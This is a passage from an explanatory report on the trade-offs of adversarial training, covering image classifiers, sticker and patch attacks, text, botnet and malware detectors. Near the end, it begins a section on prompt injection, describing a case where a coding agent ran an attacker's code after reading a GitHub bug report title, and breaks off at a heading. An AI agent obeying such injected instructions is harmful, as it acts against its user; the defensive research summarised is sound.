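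Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, no hardened CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.5%. The tables are more trustworthy, because *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) lists 75 hardened CIFAR-10 models for this budget, all with clean accuracy above 79%.

Neither the benchmark nor that list includes a model from after 2024. This may just be because the ranking has stopped receiving new entries. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked RobustBench's code in August 2025, it had not changed since March.

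### How common attacks must be for hardening to pay

A hardened classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and fewer on attacked ones, so its overall accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, $c$ the loss of clean accuracy and $r$ the gain in accuracy on attacked inputs. The two classifiers have the same overall accuracy when

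$$(1-a)\,c = a\,r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{c}{c+r}$$

For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the mean loss is 7.59 points if stand-ins count. An ordinary network normally fails on every attacked image at this budget (the one Croce and colleagues list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% under attack), so the gain from adversarial training is the full robust accuracy of 53.44%. The break-even share of attacked inputs is therefore 7.59 / 61.03, or about 12.4%, where both classifiers get 83.3% of all inputs right.

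If attackers alter only 1% of the inputs, the ordinary classifier is right 94.1% of the time and the hardened one 87.2%. If they alter 30%, the figures are 66.6% and 77.3%. By the same calculation with the directly matched losses, the two classifiers are equally accurate when attackers alter about 5% of the inputs for the $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 15% for ImageNet and 30% for CIFAR-100.

These break-even shares weight every mistake equally. A shop that mislabels a customer's photograph loses little, but someone who gets past a face-recognition lock may do serious damage. If a mistake on an attacked input does $k$ times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the break-even share becomes $c/(c+kr)$. With $k=10$, hardening the average CIFAR-10 model is worthwhile once 1.4% of inputs are attacked.

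The gain $r$ also depends on the attack. Against a weaker attack that leaves the ordinary classifier with 60% accuracy and the hardened one with 80%, $r$ is 20 points and the break-even share rises to 27.5%. Against an attack outside the budget, such as a sticker, $r$ can be zero or negative, and then no share of attacks is high enough to make up for the lost ordinary accuracy. Attackers can also change their methods when they see what works, so $a$ and $r$ are not fixed for a given application.

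Test photographs are also cleaner than many ordinary inputs. Croce and colleagues give results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three hardened networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Nobody had attacked these images, so a camera system in a foggy place would lose far more accuracy from adversarial training than it would on the clean test set. Fog is an unfavourable case, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across all the artificial corruptions, which also include noise and blur. The loss in a real application therefore has to be measured on that application's own inputs.

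### Generated images and larger networks

Hardened models have become much more accurate in recent years, mainly because researchers train larger networks on far more images. RobustBench contains several versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, that differ mostly in their training data.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
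| With extra photographs (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| With images from a better generator (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Clean accuracy rises by 8.0 points and robust accuracy by 13.6 from the first row to the last. Other parts of the training method also changed over these years, so not all of the gain is due to the data.

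Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied only the share of generated images used to train a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and learns which squares to relate to one another. Trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With half the images generated, it reached 93.3% and 71.3%. Robust accuracy was highest with 90% generated images, at 73.8%, with clean accuracy at 94.4%. Transformers overfit small datasets more readily than older designs, so accuracy without generated images was unusually low, which made the gain unusually large.

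Larger networks and longer training added a little more. With 2,000 epochs, the transformer reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% under AutoAttack. A larger version trained for 10,000 epochs reached 95.76% and 74.97%, better on both measures than any single model in RobustBench's list, which doesn't include it. Its clean accuracy is also a point above the list's ordinary network, but that network is smaller, has an older design and was trained without generated images. A fair comparison would use an ordinary transformer trained on the same images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 models reach 99.5%.

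How far can this go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict the answer. They hardened networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million generated images, using generators of differing quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on the test set, which in the case of perfect generated images is

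$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Lower-quality generators have a higher $E$, so collecting more of their images eventually stops helping.

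The formula indicated that the previous best model was too large for its dataset, so Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. Robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more computation, their best model reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Even compared with an ordinary model with 99.5% accuracy, its break-even share of attacks is 7.3%, well below the 12.4% for the average hardened model compared with an ordinary model of the same architecture.

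In the long-range prediction, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. The largest training run in the study used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of several hundred million from a single family of networks. A better design could change the constants. The prediction is good evidence that enlarging current networks is a poor way to close the gap, but weak evidence about the limit on robust accuracy.

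A developer can also recover clean accuracy by mixing the outputs of a hardened classifier and an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method in RobustBench's list, does this and reaches 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the best single network in the list. However, running two networks takes more computation for every image.

### Permitted changes that also mislead people

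A limit near 90% would make sense if about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

People did about 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters saw the same wrong object as the network. The rest had become too unclear to show any particular object.

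An attack with a budget of 8 can therefore sometimes change the true label of a tiny, blurred photograph by making one animal look like another. This is particularly likely when the attack targets a robust network, because such a network relies on shapes that people also use, and the attack has to change those shapes to fool it.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Part of this rise occurs because the raters saw only images the model got wrong, so any invalid images it got right stayed in the count. The estimate of 90.5% for human accuracy has a similar weakness, since it assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images they were not shown. The figures are also rough because there were only three raters, all from the team that built the model. They still make it likely that a perfect score on this benchmark is impossible, and that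 some of a model's failures are cases where the benchmark's label is wrong.

In a preliminary check, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in training can also produce invalid images, but they did not measure how much this lowers clean accuracy.

### Stickers, patches and eyeglass frames

A pixel budget is a poor description of what someone can do to a real object. A person who wants to fool a traffic-sign classifier can't shift every pixel of the camera's image by a few steps, but can put a sticker on the sign. The sticker covers a small area, and within that area the change can be as large as the attacker likes. If $M$ is a grid with ones where the sticker goes and zeros elsewhere, the attacker solves

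$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x + M\delta,\, y)$$

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) asked whether training against attacks limited by a pixel budget protects a model from physical ones, and whether training against more sticker-like attacks works better. They simulated three attacks that other researchers had developed: printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, stickers that disguise a stop sign, and a patch that makes a classifier see a chosen wrong object.

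Because the defender doesn't know the shape or position of the real sticker, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik trained on rectangles that the attack algorithm could place anywhere in the image. The algorithm first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then runs PGD inside the rectangle, with a budget large enough to allow strong patterns. For faces, the first step takes up to about 2,000 evaluations of the network per image. A faster version adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle and tries only the 30 positions with the largest sums.

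The traffic-sign experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images of 16 kinds of American road sign. The rectangles covered about 5% of each image. The table compares ordinary training, the best version of pixel-budget training, and two of the 16 rectangle variants. The weaker variant uses the fast search and seven PGD steps, and the stronger one uses the full search and 30 steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy, all signs | Stop signs with stickers |
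|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25.0% |
| Pixel budget of 16 | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Rectangles, weaker attack | 97.5% | 78.0% |
| Rectangles, stronger attack | 92.5% | 90.5% |

Rectangle training with the weaker attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, less than pixel-budget training did, and left the network far more resistant to stickers. Training with the stronger attack added another 12.5 points of protection but lowered clean accuracy by five more points. In such a small image, a rectangle seven pixels wide can cover much of the number on a speed-limit sign, so some training examples may have lost the information that identifies the sign. That would explain part of the extra loss in accuracy.

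The sticker results come from only 40 stop signs, and the stronger variant is the best of 16 on those same signs, so its 90.5% is probably somewhat too high. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on which variant is chosen, because even the worst of the 16 kept 71% accuracy under the strongest sticker attack.

The pixel-budget network's training did work against the kind of attack it was meant to resist. Under an attack with a budget of 8 and 20 PGD steps, the network kept 86.8% accuracy across all the signs, while the ordinary network kept 24.7%. Its training had prepared it for many small changes rather than the single large change that a sticker makes.

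Face recognition gave the clearest case for a tailored attack. The network had to recognize ten people in 224-by-224-pixel images, and the training rectangles covered about 10% of the image. The test attack was a single patch pattern that the attacker could place on any photograph.

| Share of image under the patch | Ordinary | Pixel budget of 16 | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
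| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

Rectangle training did not reduce clean accuracy here, though accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points in other measurements on the same task. It protected the network against patches up to 50% larger than the training rectangles, but the protection weakened beyond that size. Training against the standard pixel-budget attack reduced clean accuracy by five points and made the network much more vulnerable than the ordinary one to small patches, such as stickers.

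Faces may suit this kind of training because they contain redundant information. If a rectangle hides the mouth, a network can still identify one person out of ten from the eyes and the outline of the face. It can learn to rely on several regions without losing what it needs for ordinary photographs. A system that has to tell thousands of people apart needs more of the information in each face, so it could lose more accuracy.

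The eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of the image and had a shape that did not appear in training. Training directly with a pixel budget of 8 protected best among the pixel-budget methods, but accuracy still fell below 40% under strong attacks and was below 70% on clean images. Rectangle training did far better against the frames. It also helped against patterns shaped like triangles and a heart, so the protection it gave was not specific to rectangles.

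However, the protection did not extend to attacks on the whole image. With a pixel budget of 8, the rectangle-trained face networks had 0% accuracy, exactly like the ordinary one. The traffic-sign networks did better, with 39% to 47% compared with 24.7% for the ordinary network, though still far below the pixel-budget network's 86.8%. (A later section covers training on several kinds of attack at once.)

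For signs too, training against the tailored attack has the lower break-even point. One rectangle-trained network had 96.4% clean accuracy and 90.4% under a patch covering a tenth of the image, compared with 98.4% and 58.6% for the ordinary network. Its overall accuracy is higher than the ordinary network's once about 6% of signs carry such a patch. The pixel-budget network, with 96.8% clean accuracy and 70.2% under the patch, needs about 12%. Few roads will have that many patched signs, so the case for adversarial training depends mainly on how much worse it is to misread a patched sign than an ordinary one.

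All of these stickers were digital. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik argue that this makes their results a lower bound on protection, because a printed sticker also has to work from different angles and in different light. The argument is reasonable for the attacks they tested. But poor light and awkward angles also make ordinary signs harder to read, and a system in a car has to find the sign in a wider scene before classifying it. The experiments used cropped images, so they don't show how much accuracy a hardened system would lose on the road.

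## Realistic and cheap training attacks for text, network traffic and malware

Training on simulated stickers protected image classifiers against physical attacks far better than training on generic pixel changes did, and ordinary gradient methods can generate the stickers. Realistic attacks on text, network traffic and software are harder to produce. If training on unrealistic attacks, which are easier to produce, protected models just as well, defenders in these fields could skip most of that work.

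Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on three tasks: classifying short texts, detecting botnet traffic and detecting Windows malware. For each task, they hardened copies of the same model with different attacks, using equal numbers of examples, then ran the realistic attack against every copy. The table gives the average time to generate one example.

| Task | Attack | Realistic? | Seconds per example | Relative time |
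|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | Partly | 36 | 18,000 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

For text, the extra time is manageable. Attacking 7,500 news articles in each of four epochs takes about six hours with TextFooler and a little over one hour with DeepWordBug. For malware, generating 1,500 examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. Realistic attacks also take more human work. PGD comes with standard software libraries, but MoEvA2 needs an expert to write down the domain's constraints, and anyone running AIMED has to set up an isolated machine so that the malware cannot infect their own.

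### Synonyms and misspellings

The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, tweets that might be offensive, and news articles from the AG News collection. The PWWS attack replaces words with synonyms, as TextFooler does, but chooses the words differently. The DeepWordBug attack misspells words.

| Dataset | Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
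|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Tweets | None | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| News | None | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| News | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
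| News | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on TextFooler gave the best protection in every comparison, and it also protected against PWWS. Training on DeepWordBug produced between 12% and 56% of the same gain. But even the best of these models is weak. Under TextFooler, the hardened film-review classifier is right 17.7% of the time, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

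Clean accuracy on news changed by only three articles out of 1,000, but training on TextFooler lowered it by 3.19 points on film reviews (34 of the 1,066 test reviews) and by 2.57 points on tweets. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair for news, but a defender who seldom sees attacks would notice the losses on reviews and tweets.

The cheap attack was not always the cheaper one in lost accuracy. On tweets, DeepWordBug training lowered clean accuracy by 3.93 points, more than TextFooler training did, and gave about a quarter of the protection against TextFooler. By the break-even formula in the previous section, TextFooler training pays off once about 7.5% of tweets carry such an attack, and DeepWordBug training only at about 34%. Film reviews show the opposite pattern. DeepWordBug training cost 0.28 points there and breaks even at about 7%, compared with 21% for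 TextFooler. (These shares assume that the robust figures count all attacked texts.)

Extending training on DeepWordBug's misspellings from five epochs to 20 gave the model about four times as many altered texts, but its robust accuracy never reached the level achieved with five epochs of TextFooler training.

### Botnet traffic

For network traffic, training against the cheap attack protected the detector as well as training against the realistic one. Only a tiny fraction of the flows came from botnets, so Dyrmishi and colleagues measured performance on unmodified traffic by AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen botnet flow gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The last three columns give accuracy on botnet flows that FENCE had modified to look normal.

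| Botnet | AUC, ordinary | AUC, PGD | AUC, FENCE | Under FENCE, ordinary | Under FENCE, PGD | Under FENCE, FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.54 | 97.30 | 96.61 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 63.52 | 63.52 | 59.64 | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 79.96 | 78.75 | 71.91 | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |

Training on PGD examples stopped every FENCE attack, even though none of the examples described traffic that could exist. (Elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% instead of 100%.) This is probably because both attacks relied mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. A model that learns from PGD examples not to rely on this number also resists FENCE, even if the rest of the flow is unrealistic.

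PGD training also did less damage to performance on ordinary traffic. On Virut it lowered AUC by 1.21 points, compared with 8.05 for FENCE training. The gap may be due to when the attacks stop rather than how realistic they are. This experiment used the friendly version of PGD, which stops as soon as it fools the model and so tends to preserve clean accuracy. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe no such change to FENCE, and on Neris and Virut its examples ended up about four times as far from the originals as PGD's. A fair test of whether unrealistic attacks generally do less damage would stop both attacks early or neither.

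The Virut figures may also be imprecise. If 0.74% of the roughly 5,000 test flows come from the botnet, as in the training data, the AUC depends on the scores of only about 37 botnet flows. A few of them could account for the PGD loss.

### Windows malware

Training on attacks that take little compute barely helped the Windows malware detector, a random forest. The robustness figures cover only malicious files that the detector had caught before AIMED edited them. U-MoEvA2 is MoEvA2 without its constraints.

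| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| U-MoEvA2 | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The ordinary detector already withstood three-quarters of the attacks, which makes a gain of 19 points look smaller than it is. Bostani and colleagues recommend dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

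$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_{\text{hardened}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}}{100 - R_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Training on AIMED removed 18.99 of a possible 23.75 points of vulnerability, or 80%, while training on PGD removed 2.4%. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference.

Clean accuracy rose from 90.60% to 91.20%. (The paper's text gives the rise as 1.60%, but its figures give 0.6 points.) If the test set is 15% of the collection, the rise is about 16 files and could be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. The 1,500 malicious files added to the training data could have made the forest more likely to label any file as malware, but this alone doesn't explain the gain in robustness, because the PGD and MoEvA2 versions received just as many.

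But the experiment does not isolate the effect of realism. The PGD examples targeted a separate neural network, so they may not have exposed the forest's own weaknesses. PGD's changes were also tiny, far smaller than AIMED's, and raising its budget above 0.1 did not make the largest change any larger. An unrealistic attack that targeted the forest itself and made changes as large as AIMED's might have done better.

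Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report a second case in which training on gradient attacks failed, this time with a neural network, whose gradients can be computed. They used their reinforcement-learning agent to harden the antivirus detector described earlier and a version that also identifies the malware's family. Attacks with up to 1,000 edits succeeded against this version 100% of the time after ordinary training, 99.5% after gradient-based training and 0% after training on the agent's edits. Clean accuracy was 98.8% in all three cases.

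They also examined which entries in a report accounted for the detector's answers. Before hardening, the detector that separated malware from harmless programs relied heavily on files, which an attacker can usually rename without breaking the malware. Hardening made it rely less on files and more on the commands a program executed. In the family-naming version, system functions became the most important evidence. This shift makes sense as a defence because the agent could add system functions but could not replace them. Clean accuracy did not fall, perhaps because the reports contained enough other evidence to make up for the entries the detector relied on less.

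### When a cheap attack is good enough

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain their mixed results by how closely the cheap examples resemble the realistic ones. They compare the direction of the changes, using the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They also compare the size of the changes with a measure called aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

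Here $x$ is the original input, $\hat{x}$ is the altered input, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input half the distance from $x$ to $x^{nn}$. The last column of the table gives the gain in robust accuracy from training on cheap attacks divided by the gain from training on realistic ones.

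| Data and cheap attack | Cosine | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweets, DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris, PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot, PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut, PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

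These measures separate malware from the other two tasks, but they do not explain why training on misspellings gave only partial protection while training on impossible traffic gave full protection. DeepWordBug's misspellings were closer in size to TextFooler's changes than PGD's impossible traffic was to FENCE's changes on Neris, and the cosine was nearly the same for both pairs, yet DeepWordBug gave far less protection than PGD.

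Part of the problem may be that the text figures come from the model's last internal layer, while the others come from the raw features. In the last layer of a two-class model, any attack that flips the answer has to push the input towards the other class, so high cosines are unsurprising. The malware average is also unreliable. The published standard deviations are 0 for AIMED, whose average is 42, and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. These standard deviations look swapped. If they are, a few extreme files probably dominate AIMED's average.

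Coverage seems to matter more. The positive film reviews altered by TextFooler were 72% more spread out in the model's internal representation than those altered by DeepWordBug, so training on misspellings left the model unprotected in many of the places TextFooler could reach. In the traffic data, the main way to evade detection was to change a single feature, and PGD exploited it. For malware, AIMED regularly changed the features that record which system functions a program imports, while MoEvA2 hardly changed them. This is consistent with the advice of Bostani and colleagues, reported earlier, to compare the features that training attacks change with those that real attacks change.

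A defender can therefore generate a small number of realistic attacks, harden a model with an attack that takes less compute, and test it on the realistic ones before generating more. Dyrmishi and colleagues also claim that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will. "Never" is too strong, because their evidence covers only a fourfold increase in the number of examples. Bostani and colleagues found that neural networks for Android malware often became more robust as the share of attacked malware in training rose from 10% to 100%, even with unrealistic attacks. Those attacks already helped at smaller shares, so the two results may be compatible.

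### Android malware and the choice of model

How much ordinary performance is lost also depends on the model. Bostani and colleagues built a framework called Rubik to vary the model, the features, the data and the attack separately. They trained more than 1,000 malware detectors in over six months of computing. They measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are really malware, with recall $R$, the share of malware that the detector catches:

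$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps. DREBIN is the large set of yes/no features described earlier, and RAMDA is a smaller, denser set. PK-Greedy is the realistic attack that transplants code from harmless apps. All attacks in the same row have the same budget.

| Features | Model | Ordinary | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Linear | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
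| DREBIN | Decision tree | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| DREBIN | Neural network | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| RAMDA | Linear | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| RAMDA | Decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |

With PGD, the linear detector lost 13.5 points on DREBIN features and 19.5 on RAMDA. With PK-Greedy it lost at most one. The neural networks lost no more than 1.5 points with any attack, realistic or not. (Bostani and colleagues note that the F1 score of the same model can vary between training runs, so the smallest differences mean little.)

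A linear detector gives each feature one weight, whatever else the app contains. If the training attacks keep adding a harmless-looking permission to malware, the detector can only reduce that permission's weight everywhere, including in harmless apps that the permission helped to identify. A neural network can learn to discount the permission only when it appears with other signs of malware. Adjusting a linear model to correct for one attack may also undo its correction for an earlier one.

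Bostani and colleagues think that unrealistic attacks make this worse by pushing malware into regions that no real app can occupy and creating an artificial overlap between the classes. The linear results fit this explanation well.

However, training on realistic attacks may have preserved the linear detector's F1 score partly because it changed the detector so little. On DREBIN features, training it on EvadeDroid, the other realistic attack, raised robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by only 0.5%. PGD training could remove more than 60% of the linear detector's vulnerability, but with a large loss of ordinary performance. By contrast, training the neural network on PK-Greedy gave it strong protection against that attack with no loss in F1, although, as reported earlier, the protection barely extended to EvadeDroid.

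Among attacks that take little compute, training with a stronger one did not reliably make detectors more robust to realistic attacks. PGD usually makes a model more confident in its wrong answer than JSMA does, but 120 of the 240 detectors trained with JSMA withstood realistic attacks better than their PGD-trained counterparts. Neural networks often did better with JSMA, while linear detectors using DREBIN features often did better with PGD.

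The realistic attacks were again much slower. PGD and JSMA need between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds per example, while editing a real app takes more than 200 seconds. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by computing in advance which features each edit would change, then applying only those feature changes. Even so, one epoch of training a neural network on PK-Greedy can take about 15 hours. On DREBIN features, JSMA is the better choice for a neural network because it preserved the F1 score and helped against both realistic attacks in a fraction of the time.

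### False alarms

Clean accuracy can hide a serious cost in malware detection, because real systems see far more harmless files than malicious ones. Suppose that an antivirus service scans a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones each day, and that adversarial training has these effects:

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless files wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.3% |
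| Malicious files caught | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on a half-malicious test set | 97.95% | 97.95% |
| False alarms per day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Malicious files caught per day | 960 | 962 |

The original and hardened detectors have the same clean accuracy, but each day the hardened one raises 2,000 more false alarms and catches two more malicious files. About half of the original detector's alarms are real, compared with a quarter after hardening. Each false alarm may block a program that somebody needs or take up an analyst's time.

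Robust accuracy does not measure false alarms if the test attacks only malicious inputs. A detector that flags everything has a robust accuracy of 100% on such a test. AUC can also miss an increase in false alarms, because it depends only on how the detector ranks inputs. Increasing every suspicion score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, but at a fixed threshold the detector flags more attacked traffic and more normal traffic. The perfect robust accuracy of the botnet detectors could therefore have come with many more false alarms. Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for these detectors.

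A detector with very high clean accuracy can still raise many false alarms. The hardened detector of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had 99.1% clean accuracy on data in which about one-third of the programs were harmless. Its false-alarm rate would be zero if every mistake were a missed piece of malware. If every mistake were a false alarm and the test set had the same mix, the rate would be about 2.7%, or 27,000 false alarms per million harmless programs.

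Malware researchers often avoid this ambiguity by fixing the false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 0.1% of harmless files, then report how much malware it catches. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure. One of its training attacks appends misleading bytes to a file. When training included versions of this attack that could enlarge the file by up to 5%, detection of unaltered malware at that false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 17%.

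The collapse also made the detector easier to evade. Keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold that most malware no longer reached, so an attacker had less to change. Training only on versions that enlarged the file by up to 1% avoided this and lowered the attack's average success rate across all budgets from 84% to 30%.

### Raw program files

The detectors in that study read a program's bytes directly instead of a list of features. Almost any careless change to a byte breaks the program, so realistic attacks need detailed analysis of its code. One such attack, in-place replacement, swaps instructions for equivalent ones. Another, displacement, moves pieces of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that mislead the detector without changing what the program does. The Kreuk attack, named after the lead author of an earlier paper, appends bytes.

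At full strength, in-place replacement took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One pass through the training data needed 55,000 batches with four attacked files each, which would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues made the software faster, ran more than 140 attacks in parallel and stopped each one after a few rounds. This cut the time for one pass to between one and ten days.

Stopping the training attacks early was a good compromise between realism and computation. The training examples were weaker but were still built from edits meant to keep the program working. The table shows the effect for displacement, tested with attacks of up to 200 rounds on 100 malicious files.

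| Rounds per training attack | Seconds per file | Success of the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% |
| 10 | 101 | 9% |

A single round gave about three-quarters of the protection of ten rounds in less than a third of the time. Ordinary performance fell only slightly. Detectors hardened with three-round attacks caught 95.0% to 95.5% of malware at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, compared with 96.1% before hardening.

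Training on random edits of the same kind protected the detector poorly. Random displacement lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, while displacement guided by the detector's gradients lowered it to 13%. Random edits also saved little time, since choosing the most harmful edits added at most about 20% to the generation time. The random examples were as realistic as the guided ones, so realism was not enough without a search for the detector's weaknesses.

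The same group later found that training on an unrealistic attack could protect a detector better than training on any of these. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) train on altered files without requiring that they still run. Their method, GreedyBlock, alters a file in three steps.

1. It estimates how much each byte influences the detector's answer and selects between one and five continuous blocks of influential bytes.
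2. It fills these blocks with random values.
3. For up to ten rounds, it shifts the detector's numerical representation of those bytes in the direction that raises the loss, then replaces each byte with the closest real value.

Greedy, an earlier version of GreedyBlock, scattered the altered bytes through the file. GreedyBlock alters them in continuous blocks to imitate displacement and the Kreuk attack, which insert misleading bytes the same way. It also adds dropout, and it alters only one file per batch instead of half of them to keep the training data closer to ordinary files.

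The table shows the most robust detector from each kind of training. Worst-case robustness is 100% minus the success rate of the most successful of seven attacks. The seven were in-place replacement, displacement at three budgets, and the Kreuk attack at three budgets.

| Training | Worst-case robustness | Malware caught at 0.1% false alarms | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 96% | – |
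| In-place replacement | 6% | 96% | 341 days |
| Displacement | 29% | 93% | 117 days |
| Kreuk attack | 20% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three realistic attacks | 67% | 91% | 173 days |
| Greedy | 21% | 76% | 2 days |
| GreedyBlock | 83% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on GreedyBlock gave 16 points more robustness than training on all three realistic attacks. It took about one-sixteenth of the computing time and did not reduce detection at the fixed false-alarm rate. Greedy performed poorly, so low computing time alone does not explain the gain. Neither method checks whether the changed file still runs, but GreedyBlock places its changes more like a real attack would and presents them to the model less often.

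The comparison probably makes GreedyBlock look somewhat better than it is. Its detector was the most robust of 375 that Lucas and colleagues trained with different settings, and they chose it using the same 100 malicious files on which they report its robustness. Some of the gain may also come from dropout or from training for up to three epochs instead of one. The computing time also excludes the several months spent attacking all 375 detectors to find the best one.

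## Training language models to ignore injected instructions

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from a web page, email or file gives an AI agent instructions that its user did not give. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read messages, run code or spend money for its user. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an attacker only had to post a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A coding agent read the report's title and ran the attacker's code.

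Developers can train a language model to ignore injected instructions. Published results suggest this can greatly reduce successful attacks with little loss of benign utility, the model's score on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it.

### Trusted and untrusted text

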